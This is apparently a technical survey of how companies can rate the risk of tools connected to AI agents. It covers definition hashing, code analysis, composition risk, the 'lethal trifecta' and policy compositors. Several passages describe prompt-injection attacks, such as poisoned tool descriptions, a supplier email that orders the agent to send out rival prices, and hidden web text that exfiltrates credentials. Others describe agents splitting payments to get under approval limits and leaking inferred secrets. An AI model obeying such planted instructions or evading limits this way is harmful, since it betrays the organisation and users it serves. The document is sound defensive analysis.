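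Pinning works only when the company runs the server itself. On a remote server, the operator chooses the code and can replace it at any time. Afsar counted 24,135 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of these, 49.7% were available only remotely, up from 42.6% less than six weeks earlier.

Definition hashing works with both local and remote servers:

1. When the company approves a tool, the host takes its full definition from the tool list, including the name, description, input and output schemas and annotations.
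2. The host writes those fields in a fixed order and runs a hash function on the text. The function produces a short fingerprint, and in practice changing even one character produces a different one.
3. The company stores the fingerprint with the approval, under the identity of the server and the name of the tool.
4. Whenever the host fetches the tool list, it computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the stored ones.
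5. If a fingerprint differs, or a tool has none on file, the host withholds that tool from the model until someone has reviewed it.

Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list. Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that servers return tools in a constant order, so a single hash of the list could trigger a false alarm if only the order changed.

Hashing catches the main attack that *MCP-38* describes. Weeks after a security team approves a server, an attacker breaks into it and rewrites the description of its file-reading tool to include instructions for stealing keys. The new description changes the fingerprint, so the host holds the tool back. Hashing also flags `send_message`, which has no fingerprint on file.

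But the fingerprint stays the same if the operator of a remote server changes the code but not the definition. The lookup tool could start keeping a copy of every query without the host knowing. Pinning can also miss changes, because a local package can load part of its code from an outside site while it runs. Hashing also produces false alarms when an operator only rewords a description. A matching fingerprint shows only that the definition is the one the company approved, so the company needs another way to judge the tool before approving it.

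### Reading the description automatically

A language model can judge a tool's definition in seconds. *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a 2025 study of attacks that exploit ordinary tools, used a model to decide which of 12,230 tools had abilities an attacker could use. It reports a precision of 85.5% (the share of flagged tools that deserved the flag) and a recall of 98.0% (the share of tools deserving a flag that the model caught). Recall matters more than precision for setting tiers, because a missed tool leaves an agent under weak controls, while a false alarm only takes some review time. Stein's reviewers, who sorted tools into perception, reasoning and action, agreed with the model less often, 81% of the time.

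Simple rules do much worse. Yao and colleagues first used a filter that looked for signs such as destructive verbs in tool names and warnings in descriptions. They then listed every tool in 40 repositories and identified 319 as destructive. The filter had flagged 54 of these. It had failed to find 131 in the code, and had found the other 134 but not flagged them.

A model that reads only tool definitions also depends on what developers wrote in them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that 65% of tool descriptions gave only the basic function and that 7% contained security information. A description of the basic function is enough to recognise an email tool, but not to learn that a weather tool also keeps a history of the user's searches.

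### Comparing the description with the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 17,030 tools on Python servers with their code and found that 1,907, or 11.2%, didn't match. Many of these mismatches wouldn't raise a tier. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a tool that does less than its developer claims. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, make up 24.8% of mismatches, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those checked. Some other mismatches involve undeclared functions, so probably a few per cent of tools have harmless descriptions but do something risky.

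The checker collects the tool's main function, the helper functions it calls and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then asks a language model two opposite questions: whether the description and code are consistent, and whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh the reasons given for each. On 400 tools that people had labelled, the first question alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The second caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure had a precision of 96.0% and a recall of 97.5%.

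The 97% recall figure is probably too high for everyday use. Shi and colleagues drew half of the 400 tools from those their checker had flagged and half from those it had passed, but in the full dataset it passed about eight times as many as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools were mismatches, or 2.5%. Applied to all 15,123 passed tools, that rate implies about 378 misses, against roughly 1,831 correct detections. Recall would then be 1,831 / (1,831 + 378), or about 83%. This estimate rests on only five cases, but an assessor still shouldn't count on catching 97% of bad descriptions. The best existing security scanner flagged only 50 of the 197 real mismatches in the same test.

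### Code analysis with sandboxes

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) analyse tools without using language models. They use static analysis, which examines every path a program could take without running it. Their analyser produces a "synopsis" of the effects a tool can have. For a file-writing tool that also collects usage statistics, the synopsis shows that the file's content can influence both a file write and a network transmission, even if the tool's description mentions only the file.

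Static analysis must allow for the worst case wherever a tool's behavior can't be determined in advance. It can show that a tool writes files, but not whether a particular call will write to the project folder or to a system file. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that receives a policy with each call, for example "write only inside this folder". A second analysis verifies that the developer has wrapped every effect and that the tool's code can't alter the policy. The host compares the synopsis with the user's policy before each call, and the sandboxes enforce the details during the call.

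The combined approach was tested on a real server in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, the agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project online, and in the harmful version the file contains a secret key. With no protection, the system allowed everything, so it handled only the three harmless cases correctly. One fixed sandbox around the whole server also got three of the six cases right. Static analysis alone got five right but blocked a legitimate file write. The combined approach got all six right.

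Adam and colleagues demonstrated the method on six cases on one server, which is not enough to measure its accuracy. They added the hidden statistics collection themselves and assumed that a correct policy already existed. The prototype works only on tools written in Rust, and they expect more false rejections in Python and JavaScript, which many servers use. Developers also have to add the sandboxes. A remote server would also need attestation, which is proof from its hardware that it is running the analysed code.

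### Watching the tool run

A tester can also run a tool with invented data and record what it does, but often the tool won't run. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers, once each and without credentials. Of these, 195 started, 53 needed credentials and 150 failed to start properly.

A successful test shows that a tool can do something, but not that it never does anything else. If the tool runs on a remote server, the tester sees only its replies. The server runs on its operator's machines, outside any sandbox the company controls, and whatever the agent sends to it has already left the company. So even a remote tool that only looks things up can leak data through the arguments the agent passes to it.

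### Recording the result

The assessor still has to turn this evidence into a risk level. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a structured record, modelled on the lists of components that software companies publish. The record gives each tool a risk level up to T5 and lists its permissions, side effects, credentials, approval rules and logging. A formula then scores the agent out of 100 from its autonomy, its highest tool level, the sensitivity of its data, its external exposure, its memory and any weaknesses in governance. Because the formula uses the highest tool level, one dangerous tool can raise the score even if all the others are harmless.

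Dutta and Moharir filled in the record for 13 open-source agents. Seven combined high autonomy with a tool at T4 or above, and AutoGPT scored highest, at 71. The researchers then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. This shows that the software can compare two records, but not that anyone would update the record when a server's operator adds a tool. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

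The paper doesn't define what separates T3 from T4, so two assessors could reasonably place the same tool at different levels. When Dutta and Moharir scored the same agents with a second formula, the rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but only 46% of agents fell in the same category, out of five, under both formulas. They recommend using the score to decide what to review first, not to certify an agent.

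### Rating the email tool

The table below applies each method to `send_message` and shows the tier the invoice agent would get under Liu and colleagues' scoring rules if the assessor had only the evidence from that method.

| Evidence | Finding | Agent's tier |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | By default, it may destroy things and deals with outside parties | High |
| Labelled non-destructive and open-world | It adds something and deals with outside parties | High |
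| Labelled non-destructive and closed-world | It adds something inside a closed system | Medium |
| Official registry entry | The publisher controls the name it uses | No rating |
| Definition hash | The tool is new | No rating, but the host withholds it |
| Description and schema | It sends any text to any recipient | High |
| Code analysis | The message text leaves over the network | High |
| Test message to an outside address | The message arrives | High |
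| AgentRiskBOM | It acts outside the organisation, at a level the assessor chooses | Probably high |

The two labelled versions lead to different tiers, and an honest operator could have written either. Model Context Protocol notes that "external" can mean outside the company's network or just outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs. An operator who thinks of the mail system as internal might label the tool closed-world, and the agent would keep its medium tier even though it could now email strangers.

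Code analysis gives the right tier here but can't distinguish a message to the clerk from one to a competitor, because the Brown prototype limits network access by domain and every message goes through the same mail provider. The recipient field in the schema is more informative, since it shows that the model can choose any address. But code analysis could reveal that the tool sends a hidden copy of each message to its operator, which the description and a test message might not show.

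A quick reading of this tool's definition is enough, because the operator described it accurately and it is plainly an outbound tool, meaning one that can send data outside the organisation. Code analysis and test runs are more useful for tools whose definitions look harmless. If such a tool runs on a remote server without attestation, the assessor can't rule out hidden behaviour, so it is safer to score the tool by the data the agent could pass to it.

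## How do tools that are harmless alone become dangerous together?

The data an agent can pass to one tool depends on its other tools. An email tool can leak a ledger only if something else lets the agent read it. *Composition risk* is risk that arises when tools are used together and is absent from each tool alone. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one tool reads files and another sends requests to websites. Each passes its own security check, but an agent with both can read an internal document and post it to an outside server.

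### Why single-tool ratings miss it

Suppose an assessor rates tools from 1 to 3 by the harm each could do as an agent's only tool. The file reader gets a 1 because it only shows users their own files. The web client also gets a 1, because an agent with no other tools has no confidential files to send. The assessor then has to combine the ratings into one for the agent.

| Tools attached | Ratings | Maximum | Sum | Can a file leave the company? |
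|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader and web client | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Two file readers | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Ten file readers | Ten 1s | 1 | 10 | No |

The maximum is the same in every row. The sum makes ten file readers look five times as risky as the pair that can leak a contract. No formula based only on ratings can distinguish the first two rows, because their ratings are identical. The assessor also has to record what each tool does, such as reading confidential data or sending data out. Schneider and colleagues' own method, which computes combined restrictions before an agent starts, gives a combination the sensitivity level of its most sensitive tool. It still needs a separate rule to reject confidential data alongside an outbound tool.

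Rating the web client 3 in case confidential data becomes available later would be worst-case scoring again, and it would put every agent with web access in the high tier.

Scoring the whole agent works better than scoring each tool separately. The TrustX rubric scores the whole agent, and one of its twelve dimensions covers paths out of the company that run through several tools. But someone still has to find those paths, and an agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three.

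### Four forms of composition risk

An agent can pass private data to an outbound tool, as in the example of the file reader and the web client. This can happen without an attacker, since an agent that misunderstands its task might post the document by mistake. Combining tools can also put data at risk within the organisation. Schneider and colleagues describe a database tool that handles confidential records and a planning tool approved only for less sensitive internal data. If the agent uses both, the planning tool can process confidential records without the access controls they require.

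Untrusted text can also control what a powerful tool does. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let whoever wrote the web page run code on the user's machine.

Small permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to £1,000 without a manager's approval and gives it one tool that splits invoices and another that pays them. The agent could settle a £4,500 invoice in five payments of £900, each within the limit. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) found that agents built on eight models from mid-2025 or earlier usually completed harmful sequences of harmless-looking steps in simulations. In tests on real tools, GPT-4.1 did so only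 about a third of the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act and names limiting this kind of accumulation as one of two main unsolved problems.

Finally, data can become sensitive when an agent combines it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an employee's expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job, which no single record revealed, and includes this in the report that goes to the employee's manager. Intelligence analysts call this the "mosaic effect", in which unclassified pieces of information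 reveal a secret when combined.

The invoice agent could also reveal confidential information using only its two original tools. An email from a law firm mentions a project by its code name, and the ledger shows which company the project concerns. If the agent combines these facts in its answer, a clerk with permission to check the invoice might learn about a takeover. Blocking outbound tools wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to answer the clerk.

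### The lethal trifecta

Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent three abilities at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out

The danger arises because language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from ones an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. Willison named this weakness *prompt injection*, after an older attack in which text typed into a website becomes a command to its database. While doing an ordinary task, an agent can come across hidden instructions to fetch private data and send it to the attacker.

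Removing any one of the three abilities stops the theft. If the agent can't read private data, there is nothing to steal; if it can't read untrusted content, the attacker can't give it instructions; and if it can't send data out, the data can't reach the attacker. Meta later based a design rule, the "Rule of Two", on similar reasoning.

Many more tools can send data out than one might expect. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. Private data and untrusted content often come through the same tool. A mailbox, for example, contains both confidential messages and whatever strangers send.

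One server can provide all three abilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes containing that code. But such servers are rare. *Parasites in the Toolchain* looked for three very similar abilities in 12,230 tools and confirmed at least one of them in 1,062 tools. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one ability and only two had all three. A reviewer who rejected only tools with all three would therefore approve almost every tool.

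Connecting an agent to several servers can give it a dangerous combination of tools that few servers have on their own. Of the 1,360 servers in that census, 128 had a tool that brings in outside content, 155 had one that reads private data, and 96 had one that can send data out. Only two servers, or about 0.15%, had all three kinds of tool. Based on those counts and their overlaps, five servers picked at random would together have all three about 5% of the time, and ten would about 21% of the time. The real figure is likely to be higher because people don't pick servers at random. Someone setting up an office assistant, for example, would probably want email, files and web access together.

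Model Context Protocol's advice on tool annotations similarly treats risk as a property of the session instead of any single server. Its example is a tool that searches emails, whose risk depends on what else the agent has.

Willison's trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files is dangerous even without access to private data or a tool for sending data out, because an attacker can use the text to tell it to delete something. An assessor who checked only for the trifecta's three conditions would miss this risk, along with the split payments and the expense report.

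### The invoice agent before and after the email tool

The invoice agent met two of Willison's conditions on the day the company approved it.

| Condition | When approved | With the email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Yes, the confidential ledger | Yes |
| Untrusted content | Yes, emails from suppliers and anyone else who writes | Yes |
| A way to send data out | No, the findings go only to the clerk | Yes, to any address |

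Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a line to an invoice email telling the agent to look up what rival suppliers charge and send back the prices. Before the email tool was connected, the agent might have looked up the prices, but they would only have appeared on the clerk's screen. Now the agent can email them to the supplier. All three tools work as defined and every call uses a valid credential, so checks on individual tools would find nothing wrong.

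The "No" in the table depends on how the host displays the agent's answers. If the clerk's screen loads images automatically, an answer could include an image whose web address contains ledger data, and loading it would send that data to whoever runs the website. The third condition would then have been met from the first day, even without an outbound tool. The original medium tier is sound only if the host shows plain text or blocks outside images and links.

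Any of the three abilities can be the last one added. Another department might have an agent that reads and answers customers' emails but has no access to confidential data, so it too meets two of the conditions. If its host then attaches the ledger lookup, the agent can leak the ledger just as the invoice agent can, but this time the new tool only reads. The tool's operator could accurately label it read-only, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would let the agent use it without asking anybody. So a read-only tool can raise an agent's tier as much as an outbound one.

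### What the tests found

Schneider and colleagues cite *ChainFuzzer* as evidence that most vulnerabilities in agents involve several tools. Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, using GPT-5.1 as the model. They used fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs:

1. Their program searched the tools' code for dangerous operations that a tool's input could influence, such as running a command. It found 199 tools with such operations.
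2. It worked backwards to find other tools whose output could reach those 199, which gave 2,388 possible chains.
3. It wrote prompts and revised them until the agent reliably followed the chain. This worked for 2,213 prompts.
4. It inserted harmful inputs, altered them when the model refused, and checked whether the harmful effect occurred.

The program confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed several tools and 63 needed only one. A malicious user triggered 225 of them, and outside content such as a web page triggered the other 140. The 140 matter more for the invoice agent, because its user is a trusted clerk but anyone can send it email.

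The 83% is a poor estimate of how many agent vulnerabilities need several tools, because Wu and colleagues built the program to look for chains. Each chain also ended in a tool that the program had already identified as dangerous, so the figure doesn't show that all the tools in a chain were harmless alone. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 200 involved running a command or code. An assessor would give a tool that runs commands the top rating anyway, so rating the agent by its highest-rated tool would have worked in those cases. Another 97 involved tools that request web addresses, which can look harmless. At least 34 of those needed several tools, since only 63 vulnerabilities of any kind needed just one.

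The study is better evidence that testing tools separately misses how output from one tool can reach a dangerous one. A reviewer might know that a tool runs commands without realising that text from a web search can end up in those commands.

The clearest test of how harmless parts become dangerous together uses skills instead of tools. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 pairs of skills. In each pair, one skill finds something, such as a file, and the other acts on it, for example by changing its permissions. Agents were given neither skill, one skill or both, and each case was run five times in a sandbox with simulated files and services. The table shows how often the agent caused the harmful change when the request used ordinary language and didn't tell it to combine the skills harmfully.

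| Model | Acting skill alone | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

The finding skill alone never caused harm. Some of the gap between one skill and two comes from the scoring, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on that same target, and an agent with only the finding skill had little chance of doing both. The differences between models are more informative, because every model was tested on the same pairs of skills under the same rules. They show that whether a combination leads to harm depends on the model as well as the skills.

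Xie and colleagues also tested whether one skill's output could make an agent less careful about a later step. Five models installed a harmful skill 1.1% of the time on average. The average rose to 83.9% after a separate review skill endorsed it, although Claude Opus 4.6 installed it only 25% of the time. A company might well want its agent to act on a favourable security review, so this result partly measures how much agents trust a mistaken reviewer. In a third test, ten models approved 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding text was unrelated, and 34.0% when another skill had given favourable advice without authorising them.

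To test what agents reveal when they combine data from several tools, Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,000 artificial cases in which a harmless task required records from two to five tools. Each record contained a fragment of a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't need. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average but stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of their answers. The rate was 78.7% when the task needed two tools and 93.4% when it needed five. Instructions to disclose only what was necessary helped somewhat when four of the models reasoned before answering, but even the best instruction left the rate at 69.8%. No attacker was involved, so better resistance to hidden instructions wouldn't necessarily lower these rates.

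### How far do the findings carry over to ordinary use?

All three studies set up the danger in advance. Wu and colleagues tuned their prompts until agents followed the chosen chain, which raised the share of runs that did so from 27% to 95% in a sample of 200 chains. Xie and colleagues chose skills that would be harmful together, and Qiao and colleagues put a fragment of the secret in every record the agent needed. Qiao and colleagues warn that their results don't measure how often such leaks occur in deployed systems, and the same caution applies to the other two studies. The studies show what can happen once a dangerous combination is in place, but not how often ordinary users create one or anyone tries to exploit it.

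By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable to this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Willison also describes a later case in which the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny text on a web page. Google's coding application Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through its browser. These tests don't measure how often criminals succeed. Willison says vendors fixed almost all the earlier cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. A vendor can't do that when a customer combines tools from several suppliers.

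Newer models resist hidden instructions much better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's results are less reassuring for agents that read outside text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent was processing.

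An attacker's overall chance of success can exceed 3.77%, because a supplier can send more than one email. If each malicious email had that chance independently, 20 emails would give the attacker a 54% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9623²⁰). The true figure is probably lower, because a model that resists one email is likely to resist similar ones. Repetition did help attackers in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. The same kind of attack never worked in a restricted coding environment. A company therefore needs results from a setting like its own, with as many attempts as an attacker could make.

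OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against users who try to talk it out of its rules, even over longer runs, which should help against harmful sequences of small steps. But none of the three studies of combined tools, skills or data tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Resisting attackers is also a different skill from noticing that two harmless actions add up to a harmful one, and newer models aren't always better at noticing this. In Xie and colleagues' test of paired skills, GPT-5.5 caused harm about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4, so a model upgrade could make an existing combination of tools more dangerous.

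## Can the risk of a combination be worked out before the agent acts?

A company that knows which tools an agent has could look for dangerous combinations and refuse them before the agent starts. Computer scientists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and designers wanted to know whether a permission could spread to someone who shouldn't have it.

### The safety problem in access control

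In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) modelled a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights the subject has to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't have it before. The safety problem is to decide, from the starting table and the commands, whether a particular right can leak.

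Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm solves this problem for every system. Their proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and an "own" right links each subject to the next.
2. The symbols on the tape and the current state of the machine become rights in the table.
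3. Each step of the machine becomes a command that changes those rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.
4. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that could predict every leak could also decide this, so no such algorithm can exist, and the problem is *undecidable*.

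The problem becomes decidable if no command can create anything, but the worst cases probably still take exponential time. It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, a restriction Harrison and colleagues considered unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in its analysis of how hard the one-operation case is. The undecidability proof still stands. It rules out a single method for all systems, but an analyst may still be able to prove a particular system safe or find a method for a useful class of systems.

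The take-grant model describes one such class. It represents permissions as a graph, with arrows from each subject to the things it has rights over. A subject with a "take" right over something can acquire any right that thing has, and a subject with a "grant" right can pass on its own rights. If the invoice agent could take rights from a service account, and that account had the right to read the payroll, the agent could obtain that right too. Subjects can also create new objects without limit. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) nevertheless gives a method that takes time proportional to the size of the graph. A fast answer is therefore possible even with unlimited creation, if the rules for passing on rights are simple enough.

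### What carries over to agents

In the 1976 model, a system can keep creating objects, but its commands are fixed and the analyst knows them all from the start. An agent that keeps discovering tools is only loosely similar, because a new tool is more like a new command written by somebody outside the company. Future tools therefore raise a simpler difficulty than undecidability, which is that nobody can analyse a tool before it exists. Once the host has a finite list of tools with known properties, some useful questions are easy to answer. For example, a program can check in a single pass whether the invoice agent has both a tool that reads confidential data and an outbound tool.

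The theory applies much more directly to agents that can run arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a loop that has a computer run a program, adds the output to its context and repeats. Suppose the agent runs a harmless program and then, if it ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. Restricting the agent to approved tools doesn't help if one of them is an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever code it receives, because the agent can pass it the dangerous program as data.

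Real agents have time limits and finite contexts. Franco and Gershenson show that these limits make the question decidable, provided that a program can check what counts as dangerous. The answer may still take far too long to compute. If the context holds the L most recent entries and each entry has B + 1 possible values, a tester who can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine (B + 1)^L + L − 1 contexts. For ten entries with ten possible values each, that is just over ten billion, and real contexts are much larger. Reading the agent's code and weights doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. But the proofs use agents designed to be hard to check, so they don't show how hard it is to check an ordinary agent.

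Franco and Gershenson also prove that no filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all other programs through. A company can still block everything dangerous if it accepts blocking some harmless things too. For tools, this means refusing combinations based on what they could do, without trying to predict what the agent will choose to do.

### Counting and searching for combinations

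An agent with 32 tools has 496 possible pairs (32 × 31 / 2) and 4,960 groups of three. Adding a 33rd tool creates another 32 pairs and 496 groups of three. The original 32 tools have more than four billion combinations of two or more, so nobody can review them one by one.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) avoids listing every combination by using rules of the form "these capabilities together enable that one". For the invoice agent, one rule might be that reading the ledger and sending email together let ledger data leave the company. A program starts with the agent's capabilities, adds the result of every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats until nothing changes. If a forbidden outcome appears, the combination is unsafe. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set, and the program can run again whenever someone adds a rule.

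A single rule that requires several capabilities at once is enough to prove that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. Such rules seem common in practice. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once.

The program can quickly check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe one, meaning that removing any member would make it safe, by running once on the whole set and once more with each member removed. Spera states that this check belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution, which appears to be a mistake. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is slow because there can be exponentially many of them.

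Writing the rules is the harder task for a company. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for dangerous chains in the tools' source code. In its main example, one tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as deleting files, and another tool writes text to a file. An attacker can have the agent write the forbidden command into a script and then run the script. The first tool checks only the command it receives, not the script's contents. Neither tool's code calls the other, so ordinary program analysis finds no connection between them. The search therefore uses a language model to suggest connections and fixed checks to discard implausible ones.

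The search covered 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools and found 8,422 possible chains. Analysts tested 20 of them in a sandbox and confirmed 19. In all 19, the final tool did not cause the harmful effect when the analysts ran it without the earlier step. The sample is small, but it is good evidence that a program can find real chains before any agent uses them.

The search covers only chains within one server. The average server in the study has about nine tools, which make 36 pairs, whereas the full collection of 90,200 tools would make about 4.1 billion. A company would need to search only among its own agent's servers, but it would need the source code for all of them, which it can't get for many remote servers.

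### Labelling tools with two colours

Labels are a simpler approach because each tool can be labelled separately. In *MCP Colors*, Kellogg (2025) proposes two. A tool is red if it brings in untrusted content and blue if it performs a critical action, which Willison (2025) describes as something you wouldn't want an attacker to be able to trigger. A tool can also have no colour. An agent may have red tools or blue tools, but not both.

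For the invoice agent, the mailbox reader is red because anyone can send email to the mailbox. The ledger lookup has no colour, and the email tool is blue. The agent passes the check when the company approves it, but fails as soon as the host discovers the email tool. A company with 32 tools must label each one, and a program can then check any combination immediately. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools, which left time to define the colours precisely.

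The scheme leaves out the private-data condition of Willison's lethal trifecta because Kellogg always works with private data and so treats that condition as met. As a result, it doesn't cover accidental leaks. An agent with the ledger lookup and the email tool, but no untrusted content, has only one blue tool and no red ones, so the scheme allows it even though it could email the ledger to the wrong person by mistake. The rule can also be too strict. A browser that reads web pages and submits forms is both red and blue, so no agent could have one.

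Kellogg suggests two ways to loosen the rule. Someone could "de-colour" a red input by checking it, much as a website checks what a user types into a form. Or a company could replace each colour with a scale from 1 to 5 and set its own limits, so that a partly trusted document counts as less risky than an anonymous web page. Kellogg doesn't test either idea in the post, and if attackers fooled the check, an agent would have both colours without anyone noticing.

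### How Microsoft's compositor combines tool policies

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), which Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft described in July 2026, uses more detailed labels. Each tool has a six-part policy, and the compositor combines most of these parts into one policy for the whole set of tools.

| Part of the policy | Possible values | Value for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
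| Security controls | Allow, Restrict or Deny for each control listed | The strictest value for each control |
| Classification | Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest level |
| Transmission prohibition | Yes or no | Yes if any tool has it |
| Flow direction | Inbound, outbound, both or internal-only | None, but some checks ask whether any tool is outbound |
| Permitted network zones | A list of zones, or any zone | The zones that every tool permits |
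| Maximum session lifetime | A number of hours | The shortest lifetime |

The controls come from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One example is "boundary protection", which governs data crossing the edge of the organisation's network.

The classification of a set of n tools is C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ), where C₀ is the classification of the data the agent starts with and C₁ to Cₙ are the classifications of the tools. The set may run only in zones permitted for every tool, Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ, where Z₁ to Zₙ are the tools' lists of permitted zones. The session lifetime is the shortest of the tools' lifetimes.

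The compositor goes through four steps, and any of them can refuse the set:

1. **Compatibility.** It refuses policies that contradict each other, for example if one tool prohibits external transmission and another explicitly permits the public internet.
2. **Controls.** It takes the strictest value of each control. If one tool sets a control to Deny, the other tools can't outvote it.
3. **Data flow.** It computes the combined classification, prohibition and zones. It refuses the set if an outbound tool is present and either a prohibition applies or the classification is Confidential or above. It also refuses if no zone suits every tool.
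4. **Denied flows.** If the set has an outbound tool and a classification above Public, it refuses if any control on data crossing boundaries is at Deny.

The third step has two modes. In *clearance mode*, the default, every tool must be classified at least as high as the whole set, so a tool approved for Internal data can't join a set that handles Confidential data. In *taint mode*, the compositor skips this requirement but still keeps Confidential data away from outbound tools. A second phase of DSCC tracks the data the agent touches while it runs.

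Because the rules use only maximums, minimums and intersections, adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but never loosen it. Schneider and colleagues call this property *monotonicity*. A refused set therefore stays refused when more tools are added, so a program that has refused a pair needn't check any larger set containing that pair.

### The invoice agent in both modes

The catalogue Schneider and colleagues used has policies for a database tool and an email sender, which fit the ledger lookup and `send_message`. It has no policy for a mailbox reader, but its policy for reading an internal wiki is a reasonable substitute.

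| | Mailbox reader | Ledger lookup | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Internal | Confidential | Internal |
| Flow direction | Internal-only | Internal-only | Outbound |
| Prohibits transmission | No | No | No |
| Maximum lifetime | 48 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Control at Deny | Information flow | None | Boundary protection |

In clearance mode, the compositor rejects the invoice agent even without the email tool, because the ledger raises the set's classification to Confidential and the mailbox reader is cleared only for Internal data. The company could reclassify the mailbox reader as Confidential so that the original agent passes, which seems fair since people send confidential messages by email. The email tool would still fail on its clearance, and raising its classification wouldn't help because the set would then contain an outbound tool and Confidential data.

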